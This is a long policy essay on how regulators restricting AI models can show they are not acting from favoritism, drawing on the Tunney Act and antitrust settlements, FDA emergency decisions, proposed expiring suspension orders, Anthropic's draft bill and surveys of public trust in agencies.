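Outsiders also need to know that nobody rewrote the evidence while it was sealed. A cryptographic commitment can show this using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Security researchers have long published hashes of flaws they found so they could later prove they knew of them.

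A regulator would first write down its secret criteria, or its test results, in a document m. It would then generate a long random number r, join the two, and publish the hash c somewhere with a reliable date, such as the Federal Register:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

The symbol ‖ means "joined to." When secrecy is no longer needed, the regulator releases m and r. Anyone can then recompute the hash on an ordinary computer and check whether it matches c.

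The random number is essential when the secret is short. If the regulator committed to a passing score between 0 and 200 without adding a random number, a developer could quickly hash all 201 possible scores and see which one matched. A long random number leaves too many possibilities to try.

If the government had published a hash of its federal review framework in August, it could now withhold the text from Protect Democracy and still prove later that it had not changed the thresholds to catch a particular company. The hash would not show that the thresholds were sensible or that officials had applied them. Nor would it show that a test result was true, since a false report can also be hashed.

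A dishonest official could also commit to several versions of a document and open only the convenient one. To prevent this, the regulator should publish a numbered list of its commitments, one for each decision, and be required to open all of them eventually. An official could still refuse to open a commitment, or lose the random number needed to open it, so a court should hold a copy of both the document and the number.

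The regulator can also hash each test task separately. If it gives every developer the same list of 200 hashes before testing, it can later reveal a single task without exposing the others, and outsiders can confirm that the critic and the favored company faced the same task. A judge could also open a random sample immediately. If an official had slipped 20 unfair tasks into the 200, a judge who opened 20 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one, and the other 180 tasks would stay secret.

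## Recording political contacts and negotiated settlements

A company fighting a restriction will press for the evidence behind it, but a company that has made a deal with the government has no reason to. Suppose a regulator suspends two developers' models for the same weakness. One developer hires a friend of the president, who persuades the regulator to lift the order in exchange for a new filter and a promise to build a data center in a swing state. The other developer's model stays suspended for two more months. The first developer has no reason to complain, and the second may never learn what its rival offered.

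Outsiders who object to a waiver, settlement or lifted order usually can't sue. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

Antitrust provides the most evidence on how to expose this kind of favoritism. The US Justice Department settles most of its antitrust cases, and since 1974 a law has required part of the settlement process to be public.

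### The ITT affair

In 1969 the Justice Department sued to stop the conglomerate ITT from acquiring three companies, including the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. Under a 1971 settlement, ITT kept Hartford and agreed to sell several smaller businesses. The department published the terms without explaining them.

In February 1972 a newspaper column published a memo, attributed to an ITT lobbyist, that linked the settlement to ITT's pledge to help pay for that year's Republican convention. The lobbyist later denied writing it. Richard Kleindienst, who had worked on the case as deputy attorney general, was then seeking Senate confirmation as attorney general. He told senators that the department had worried that having to sell Hartford would hurt ITT's shareholders, and he denied that the White House had pressured him. But President Nixon had telephoned him in April 1971 and ordered him to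 drop an appeal in one of the ITT cases. Kleindienst pleaded guilty in 1974 to failing to testify fully.

The Sling's *No, The Tunney Act Won't Save Democracy* acknowledges that nobody proved ITT had bought the settlement. The government had lost two of the three lawsuits, so an honest official might have settled. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether ITT had bought the settlement.

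### What the Tunney Act requires

Congress responded with the Tunney Act, named after Senator John Tunney of California. When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, the Act sets out five steps:

1. The department files the proposed settlement with a federal court and publishes it at least 60 days before it takes effect.
2. It publishes a competitive impact statement, which explains the case, the terms, any unusual circumstances and the alternatives it "actually considered."
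3. Anyone may comment within 60 days, and the department must publish the comments and its response.
4. The company lists every communication that it, or anyone acting for it, had with federal officials about the settlement. Its lawyers in the case don't have to list their own talks with the Justice Department.
5. A judge decides whether the settlement is "in the public interest." The judge may hear witnesses and let outsiders take part, but doesn't have to.

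### How often judges refuse

Judges almost never refuse a settlement. *Antitrust consent decrees* counts 180 proposals in the Act's first six and a half years. The few refusals that scholars discuss came in the following decades, and neither of the two best known concerned a merger.

In 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin rejected a settlement with Microsoft, partly because it ignored practices he had read about in a book. The D.C. Circuit reversed him, saying that a judge could not take over the attorney general's role unless a settlement appeared to make "a mockery of judicial power." In 2012 Judge Richard Matsch rejected a settlement with two energy companies accused of agreeing not to bid against each other for gas leases. He thought the payment was no more than the "nuisance value" of the lawsuit. He approved a new version in April 2013, after the companies agreed to pay about twice as much,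 according to The National Law Review's *Natural Gas Companies Settle Antitrust Suit Stemming from Joint Bidding* (2013).

Congress rejected the "mockery" standard in 2004 and required judges to consider a list of factors, but this seems to have changed little. *Still Mocking Judicial Power?* (Frank, 2017) quotes a later court that thought the amendments had "effected minimal changes."

The Act may have had more influence than the number of refusals suggests. Anderson (2007), in *Mocking the Public Interest*, points out that judges insisted on changes to the 1982 settlement that broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly and to the 1984 settlement with its rival GTE. Anderson also thinks the prospect of close review probably deterred some corrupt deals. That is plausible, but nobody can count the deals that officials decided not to make.

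A judge's approval is therefore very weak evidence of good faith. If, hypothetically, judges approve 99% of honest settlements and 97% of corrupt ones, an honest settlement is only 1.02 times as likely to be approved as a corrupt one. The Act's disclosures are more useful if they are complete.

### HPE and Juniper

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations, after Cisco. The department settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial. A group of states then joined the court's review of the settlement and spent almost three months collecting documents and testimony. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what they found in his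 *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

HPE had hired three well-connected advisers. William Levi had helped choose candidates for senior Justice Department jobs. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, the head of the department's Antitrust Division. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had connections to the vice president and the CIA director. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor and to invest in the United States. Slater's staff called the license inadequate and wanted HPE to sell Juniper's whole competing business. Her deputy, Roger Alford, testified that, according to Slater, Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she didn't approve the settlement.

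In June HPE bypassed Slater and went to Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, and Stanley Woodward, another senior official. The Antitrust Division's staff kept preparing for trial until HPE's lawyers told them there was a deal. HPE also drafted the competitive impact statement. The settlement required HPE to license the software and sell Instant On, a product line for smaller businesses with about 0.1% of the disputed market. The department fired Alford and another deputy, William Rinner, in July, and Slater resigned in February 2026.

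HPE, however, said it had appealed to senior officials because the division kept changing its mind about whether a license was enough and was not taking the merger's national-security benefits seriously. The government's case also had weaknesses. HPE and Juniper together had about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts generally presume that a merger is illegal, and staff may have recommended against suing. An impartial official might have accepted a weak settlement, though perhaps not this one.

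Judge Pitts found that both sides had broken the Act's disclosure rules. HPE's list of contacts left out Schwartz's talks with Mizelle and Woodward, as well as meetings with officials at the CIA and the Pentagon. The department had told the public that a trial was its only alternative, although it had also considered broader sales, a price freeze and HPE's investment plan.

The judge approved the settlement anyway, on August 12, 2026. The states' work had made up for the missing disclosures, and he could not reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it. If he had refused, the government might also have dropped the case and let the merger stand without conditions.

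California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the court had approved the HPE-Juniper settlement "under duress" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*). HPE's lawyers at Gibson Dunn stressed that the judge had rejected every substantive challenge by the states. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reported that legal experts questioned whether the Tunney Act still had any force. On August 17, several states were considering an appeal (Vasant, 2026, *US states 'disappointed' by HPE-Juniper order as they consider 'options'*).

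HPE listed five meetings but omitted the contacts that most suggested political influence, which made the negotiations look fairly ordinary. Outsiders learned of those contacts because the states opposed the deal and could question witnesses under oath. A dishonest company can file the same short list as an honest one, so the list is good evidence only if someone with a reason to find omissions can check it.

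### Cases the Act doesn't cover

The Tunney Act doesn't apply if the Justice Department drops a case. In 2025 it dropped its lawsuit against American Express Global Business Travel, which was buying a competitor. The Sling notes that the company had hired Brian Ballard, a lobbyist who had raised $50 million for Trump's 2024 campaign. The Biden administration had sued in its last days, so the new officials may honestly have disagreed with the lawsuit. But they didn't have to list their contacts or defend the decision to a judge.

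Antitrust law lets states challenge a merger themselves. Twelve states sued in July 2026 after the department cleared Paramount's $81 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. They settled in September on terms that many critics considered too weak, according to *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). States have no similar right to restore a federal restriction on an AI model.

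The Act also doesn't cover cases that go to trial, such as AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, the owner of CNN. Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to block the deal and often attacked CNN's coverage of him. Makan Delrahim said in 2016 that he saw no major antitrust problem with the deal, but after becoming head of the Antitrust Division, he sued to stop it in November 2017. Delrahim denied that the White House had influenced him. He also had a consistent policy reason for refusing to settle for promises about AT&T's future conduct, because he thought the government was bad at enforcing such promises.

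When the Justice Department sued to block AT&T's merger with Time Warner, AT&T asked for records of the department's contacts with the White House. Judge Richard Leon refused the request in February 2018 because AT&T had not shown that the government had singled it out. He ruled for AT&T in June because the government had failed to prove that the merger would harm competition, and he never had to decide what the government's motive was.

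Before the lawsuit, the Justice Department had reportedly suggested that AT&T could settle by selling either the Time Warner division that included CNN or the satellite company DirecTV. If AT&T had sold CNN, the court's Tunney Act review would have focused on whether the sale protected competition, and a punishment for the network's journalism could have passed as an ordinary antitrust remedy.

### Investigations as pressure

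An investigation can hurt a company even if the government never brings a case. John Elias, a career lawyer in the Antitrust Division, told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2020 that Attorney General William Barr had ordered full investigations of ten mergers in the cannabis industry because he disliked the business. Staff had seen little reason for concern. Elias said Makan Delrahim, who headed the division, had told staff the industry was unpopular on the fifth floor, where Barr had his office. In the first investigation, the division demanded documents from MedMen, which was buying its competitor PharmaCann, and received about 1.3 million. It cleared the deal in September 2019, and MedMen called it off the next month.

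The department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which reported to Barr, had already reviewed the complaint. It concluded that the investigations were reasonable, partly because federal law prohibited cannabis and the division knew little about the market. It added that the investigations would not have broken any rule even if Barr had acted out of dislike for the industry. The office addressed whether there was misconduct, but not whether the division would have investigated similar mergers in another industry.

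In 2025 the FTC pursued two targets on the theory that advertisers might be illegally boycotting media outlets over politics. Only one of them, Media Matters, resisted. The liberal group had reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. The FTC demanded documents from the group in May, and the group sued. In August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand because she thought the group would probably prove it was retaliation, and the FTC appealed.

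The FTC allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged firm not boycott media outlets over their politics. Omnicom agreed, so it had no reason to ask a court whether the condition was political. The public could comment on the settlement, but the Tunney Act doesn't require a judge to review FTC settlements.

### ZTE and the trade talks

Export controls have even fewer safeguards than antitrust. In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE soon stopped its main operations.

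On May 13 President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote. The next day he linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with China, although Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said enforcement was separate from trade. In June the Commerce Department replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow, new management and compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress left the provision out of the final law.

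The new terms were severe, and monitors inside ZTE may have protected American technology better than a ban that could have bankrupted the company. But the department had not withdrawn its finding that ZTE had lied. The president's posts are the best evidence that trade influenced the decision. If he had made the same request by telephone, no rule would have required a public record of it.

### The government's lists of approved customers

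Officials dealt with AI companies in a similarly informal way in the summer of 2026. On June 26 OpenAI said it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers approved by the administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not name any of the roughly 20 customers cleared by then. The company called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become the default. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

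CNBC reported in July 2026 that the government would also have to approve the partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own cybersecurity programs (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies."

The denial and the reports could both be narrowly accurate, since approving customers differs from approving a release. But if the government chooses the customers, it largely determines the release's scope. The index of withheld records in the Protect Democracy case supports CNBC's sources, because most of its entries are notices of which partners the government had cleared.

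Officials may have good reasons to choose who gets access to a model. They may know from intelligence that a company has a compromised supplier, and power companies and hospitals probably have a more urgent need than most for a model that finds software flaws. Hackers could also use a published list of approved users to decide whose account to steal.

A security firm left off the list may not know that anyone considered it, and OpenAI has little reason to protest on its behalf. Someone trusted with the names could compare the political donations of the companies that officials approved and rejected. Large companies donate more and run more critical infrastructure, so the comparison would have to be among companies of similar size in the same industry.

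### Grok

The federal government's use of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, may be a case of leniency. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, though the two quarreled publicly the following year. In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, Branch (2026) argues that federal agencies have ignored their own safety rules to benefit xAI. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has campaigned against federal use of Grok.

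The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images of people without their consent over a few days around the start of 2026, including tens of thousands of images of children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the European Union opened an investigation. Meanwhile, the US Energy Department was trying Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. The department's inventory listed pre-deployment testing as still "in-progress." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would also run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Under government guidance, agencies are to test high-impact AI before using it and stop if they can't reduce the risks.

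This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The worst failures involved images on a public platform, and an official might reasonably consider them irrelevant to summarizing documents. Grok was also cheap under a government-wide purchasing agreement. The Pentagon had given xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreements of the same size, so xAI was not the only company it favored.

The comparison with Anthropic is more troubling. Weeks after announcing the plans for Grok, Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other vendors' models. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms and xAI had not. That would not be a safety reason, though it would not necessarily be political favoritism toward Musk.

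Outsiders could use the Energy Department's inventory to test the charge of leniency. If the department was also using other companies' chatbots before it had finished testing them, it was probably careless with everyone. If Grok was the only one, the charge would be much stronger.

### An equivalent for AI

A law on AI restrictions could borrow the Tunney Act's steps and correct the weaknesses that the antitrust cases exposed.

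| Tunney Act | Weakness | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company lists its contacts | HPE left out the most revealing ones | Officials and companies file separate lists, which outsiders can compare |
| The government describes the alternatives it considered | The Justice Department mentioned only a trial | The regulator publishes every condition that either side proposed, and why it accepted or dropped each one |
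| The public comments before a judge approves the settlement | HPE had completed its purchase long before the review ended | The model returns to the market at once, followed by 14 days of comment and a published response |
| A judge reviews the settlement | The government can drop the case | Comparable companies can demand the same terms |
| Only settlements count | Dropped cases escape | The rules also cover waivers, lifted orders and abandoned investigations |

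The contact log should include requests to restrict a model as well as requests to spare one. A log kept before the June order against Anthropic would have shown which of the companies that called officials sold competing models. The log should also cover intermediaries. In 2017 AT&T paid $600,000 to Michael Cohen, Trump's personal lawyer, partly for advice about the Time Warner merger, and the public learned of it only in May 2018. The FCC's disclosure rule is a workable model. In many proceedings, anyone who lobbies the agency in person must file a summary within two business days.

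The published settlement should include any promises unrelated to safety. HPE's draft settlements included promises of investment in American factories and universities. O'Brien reported that Trump has raised the idea of the government owning a stake in the leading AI companies. If a developer gave the government shares while officials were reviewing its model, the public would need to know. The settlement should also list any security commitments, such as those Anthropic made in June.

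The Justice Department has kept settling most of its antitrust cases during half a century under the Tunney Act, which weakens the objection that companies can't negotiate frankly if they have to publish their offers. The regulator could still redact details that would help an attacker, or delay publishing them, as long as it published the names of the people who met, the date and the subject.

Officials can also leave a call off the log, which is a harder problem to solve. HPE suffered no penalty for its omissions, so the next company has little reason to be more careful. An AI law could let a court reopen any settlement if either side had hidden a contact. The company would then risk losing the deal, which should make it insist on a complete log.

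The right to equal terms would do the most to expose favoritism, because it would give rival developers a reason to sue. In the example of the two suspended models, the second developer could read its rival's settlement, offer the same filter and ask for the same release date. If the regulator refused, it would have to explain to a judge what made the second model more dangerous.

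## Emergency restrictions

Comparing a model with its rivals, finding an independent evaluator and collecting public comments all take days or weeks. A model that helps criminals break into hospital networks can do serious damage within hours. A regulator may therefore have to stop a model before it can show that its reasons are honest. An official with a grudge can claim the same urgency, and on the first day outsiders can do little to tell whether the claim is honest.

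They can learn more from what the regulator does next. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA made two emergency decisions on thin evidence and handled the weeks after each very differently.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug. In March 2020 laboratory work and a few small studies suggested it might help against the coronavirus, and President Trump promoted it. On March 28 the FDA authorized doctors to give it and the related drug chloroquine to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The agency published its authorization letter but did not consult an advisory committee or set a date for reconsidering.

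Rick Bright, who led the federal agency that had requested the authorization, lost that job in April. In a whistleblower complaint in May, he said that political appointees had pressed him to support the drugs and that he had accepted a narrow authorization to prevent a wider one. The health department disputed his account, and Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, denied that the president had pressured him. An impartial official might have made the same decision, since doctors had no proven treatment at the time and knew the drugs well.

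On June 5 the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported that about 26% of patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 24% of those given usual care. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, eleven weeks after granting it, although Trump still spoke well of the drug. The agency eventually followed the evidence, but it had never committed itself to a deadline or a test, so it corrected its decision only when somebody else's trial produced a clear answer.

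### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop using Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women had developed rare blood clots with low platelet counts, and one had died. The agencies announced the number of cases and the number of doses given, about 6.8 million. They also explained that they were acting quickly because the usual treatment for clots could make these patients worse, and doctors needed to know.

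Trump, by then out of office, suggested that the FDA had acted for political reasons or because friends at Pfizer had asked it to. Other critics thought that six cases in nearly seven million doses did not justify a pause. Both groups could argue from the same published figures that the agencies used.

The CDC's outside advisers met in public the next day. They declined to vote because they wanted more data, and met again on April 23. By then officials had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died. The advisers also saw that officials had found no confirmed case of the same combination of symptoms after more than 180 million U.S. doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. They voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination, and the agencies lifted the pause that day and added a warning. The danger was real, and in May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would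 not take another.

### What differed

In 2021 the agencies published figures that others could use against them, compared the vaccine with its rivals, and had outsiders reviewing the decision within a day. In 2020 the FDA did none of these things before its hydroxychloroquine authorization took effect. The 2021 pause also worked against the Biden administration's goal of vaccinating people as quickly as possible, whereas the hydroxychloroquine decision gave President Trump what he wanted.

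The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 2021 officials already had systems that collected reports of side effects from across the country, while nobody had good data on hydroxychloroquine in March 2020. An AI regulator that does not routinely test models will be in the weaker position of the 2020 officials when an emergency comes. The hydroxychloroquine decision may also have been too lenient, so an emergency permission needs a date for reconsideration as much as an emergency ban does.

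### An order that expires

Officials can easily promise a time limit because they can renew the order. In March 2020 the CDC issued an order that let border officials expel migrants without the usual asylum process, to keep COVID-19 from spreading in crowded border stations. It was meant to last 30 days, but the CDC renewed it in April and made it indefinite in May. Two years later the agency decided to end it, but a federal judge blocked the decision, and the order stayed in force until May 2023. The Associated Press reported that the agency's experts had opposed the order and that Vice President Mike Pence had told its director to issue it anyway.

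An expiry date is much better evidence of good faith if each renewal requires something that an official acting on a pretext would struggle to supply. A law for AI models could work like this:

1. **Day 0:** The regulator may suspend a model for seven days on reasonable grounds. It publishes a written reason the same day, with the criterion the model failed and the conditions for lifting the order. It can't replace that reason later with a better one.
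2. **Day 2:** The company receives the evidence. It may ask a reviewer outside the agency to decide within five days whether there was an emergency.
3. **Day 7:** The order lapses unless the regulator has tested comparable models and can show that this one more likely than not exceeds the published limit. If so, it may renew the order for 21 days.
4. **Day 28:** A further renewal, of up to 60 days, needs a hearing before a judge and clear and convincing evidence.
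5. **Afterwards:** The regulator must use its ordinary procedure. It may not issue another emergency order on the same evidence.

American aviation law already has something like the outside reviewer. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds an airline with an emergency order, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there was an emergency. The board must decide within five days.

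The burden of proof should rise because missing evidence becomes more informative with time. Suppose the regulator thinks on the first day that there is a 40% chance that a jailbreak is dangerous. Suppose also that a month of testing would confirm a real danger 90% of the time and wrongly confirm an imaginary one 10% of the time. These figures are invented. If the month ends without confirmation, the chance that the danger is real is:

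(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

On the first day of an emergency restriction, a lack of proof of danger means almost nothing, because nobody has looked for any. Even a 7% chance of a catastrophe may be too high, so the regulator should have to prove only that the risk exceeds the published limit, not that a disaster will happen. The limit can be very low for the worst harms.

### A suspension from day to day

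Suppose the chief executive of a developer called Tarn criticized the president on television last week. On Monday a security firm tells the regulator that a jailbreak makes Tarn's new model write attacks on the software in hospital drug pumps. The regulator's staff try the jailbreak ten times, and it works four times. That evening the regulator suspends public access to the model for seven days. In a one-page notice, it reports these numbers without describing the jailbreak and promises to lift the suspension once the jailbreak works in fewer than one attempt in 100.

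On Wednesday Tarn receives the transcripts. It replies that the flaws are old and that rival models can exploit them too, and it asks the outside reviewer to end the suspension. The reviewer refuses because the attacks work on pumps that hospitals are using.

By Sunday the regulator has run 50 similar tasks on Tarn's model and four rivals, one of them made by a large donor to the president. Tarn's model completes 31 tasks and the best rival completes 2, a gap of 58 percentage points with a 95% range of roughly 43 to 73, so the regulator renews the order. If the donor's model had completed 30 tasks, Tarn's would have shown hardly any uplift, and the regulator would have had to let the order lapse or restrict both models under some other published criterion.

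On day 20 Tarn submits a new filter. An independent evaluator tries the method against it 1,000 times and succeeds once, so the regulator lifts the order on day 22. If the regulator had refused, it would have had to explain to the judge on day 28 why the condition it published on the first day was no longer enough.

Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to compare Fable 5 with rival models by the seventh day of its 18-day order against the model.

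### Weaknesses of the design

An official can still hurt a company with the initial seven-day restriction, especially by timing it to coincide with a launch. The outside reviewer would expose a baseless order but could not bring back lost customers. A law could require the government to compensate the company if the reviewer finds that the order had no reasonable grounds. Requiring compensation whenever a suspicion turned out to be wrong would go too far, because honest regulators would hesitate when they need to act quickly.

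Automatic expiry could also let a dangerous model back on the market if the regulator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in the framework that OpenAI proposed to Congress. The framework requires the government to test models before release, but the tester can't block a release, and the developer may go ahead if the tester misses its deadline, so the requirement depends on the tester having enough staff. To reduce this risk with an expiring order, a judge could grant one short extension for unfinished tests, and the time limit could be paused while a company withheld access to its model.

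### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Congress has not created any such procedure. In June Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. The 37-page draft does not name Anthropic, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has confirmed that it is Anthropic's.

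Under Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, at first for 45 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

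Requiring a judge's approval first would be strong protection against pretext, because an official with a grudge would have to convince the judge before the company lost any sales. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule. If Amazon's jailbreak was as minor as the company says, the government would probably have failed to meet this standard in June.

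Safety advocates objected that the government would also fail to get a court order when the danger was real. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order than it is now, since it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

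Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent. He notes that the government already did this with Fable 5, though in a "terrible ad hoc fashion," and would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court. He takes the risk of abuse seriously but suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first.

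An Anthropic spokesperson initially defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino was more conciliatory in a later reply, which Mowshowitz quotes. He said that the power to halt a model needed guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He added that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the passages on state law.

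Cimino compared the court procedure with the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace law lets a judge act before hearing the employer. Such an order can last no more than five days, so the precedent is closer to a short, temporary order than either man's argument suggests.

| Route | Who can stop a model | When a judge reviews it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
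| Export control, as in June | The Commerce Department | Only if someone sues | Until the department lifts it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the department's request | Before the model stops | 45 days at first |
| OpenAI's framework | Nobody | Not applicable | Release waits only for the testing deadline |
| Expiring order | The regulator | By day 28, after an outside reviewer | Seven days at first |

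The advocates are right that a judge should weigh both harms, and a few days of delay could be disastrous if a model is already helping an attacker. Anthropic has a good case that the judge should be independent, since a pretext relies on deference to officials. The law could let a regulator act alone for seven days, then require review by a judge who owes it no deference.

It is less clear whether the draft would prevent another export-control letter like the one the government sent in June. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it does not replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers. If Cimino is right, an official who expected to lose in court could send an export-control letter instead.

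Dario Amodei has since gone further than the draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes legislation on testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to go further in most areas.

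Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill. A law that made the court procedure the only one allowed would take the June shortcut away from President Trump, but he could veto it.

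## What persuades a distrustful public

Even if Congress enacted a careful procedure for emergencies and the regulator had good evidence of its honesty, many Americans might still assume that the next restriction was a vendetta. Researchers have tested whether openness and fairness increase trust, mostly in studies of local government, police and vaccines. The gains were usually small, and in some experiments trust fell.

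### Trust depends on who is president

The FDA is probably the safety regulator Americans know best, and their trust in it now depends heavily on who runs the government. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that confidence in the FDA and two other health agencies fell in 2025, after President Trump returned to office and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. By August 2026, the center found, 59% of Americans were confident that the FDA provides trustworthy health information, compared with 87% for their own doctor or nurse.

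The two parties moved in opposite directions. Until September 2024, between 87% and 94% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic had confidence in the agencies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also reported that their confidence then dropped sharply, while Republican confidence in the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rose by about a quarter as much as Democratic confidence fell. In a 2025 survey by the health research organization KFF, 67% of Democrats trusted the FDA's information about vaccines, down from 86% in 2023, while the share among Republicans rose from 42% to 52% (WYDaily, 2025).

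Trust in the CDC's recommendations swung more. Over one year, it fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans, according to the de Beaumont Foundation's *Poll*.

Some of this is a reasonable response to changes in the agencies' leaders and policies, but it means that a regulator's trust ratings are a poor measure of its procedures. Many people seem to distinguish politicians from staff. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had confidence in career scientists at the health agencies and only 43% in the agencies' leaders, according to *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). In *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2026), 68% said that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the agencies' recommendations.

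In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. In another Pew survey that year, which used a different question, 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI well and 47% did not. Republicans (54%) were more trusting than Democrats (36%). Both surveys predate the order against Anthropic's Fable 5, so they don't measure how that dispute affected opinion.

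### Whether disclosure raises trust

The experiment closest to the problem of AI restrictions took place in the Netherlands. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues asked 1,546 adults to read about one of three agencies, which supervise financial markets, schools and health care. A control group read only a general description of the agency. The other groups also read that it had caught an organization breaking the rules, given it a second chance, and punished it a year later. Some of these groups also learned how the agency had reached the decision to punish, why, or both.

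People who learned about the decisions trusted the school and health inspectorates more than the control group did. For the financial regulator, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all three agencies, the information accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Explaining the reasons for a decision raised trust no more than reporting the decision alone, except for the school inspectorate.

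The result is encouraging, but most respondents already trusted these agencies before the experiment began, so it is weak evidence about people who suspect a vendetta. Three of the researchers also worked for the agencies. The finding could still be right, but the study is worth repeating without them.

An earlier experiment had less favorable results for openness. *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 381 students in the Netherlands and 279 in South Korea. Some visited web pages about their government's work, on air pollution for the Dutch and identity theft for the Koreans, while others saw no pages. The students then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty from 1 to 5.

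| What the Korean students read | Competence without it | Competence with it |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of how officials reached a decision | 2.66 | 1.73 |
| The advantages and drawbacks of a policy | 2.37 | 1.97 |
| Poor results from a policy | 2.93 | 1.87 |

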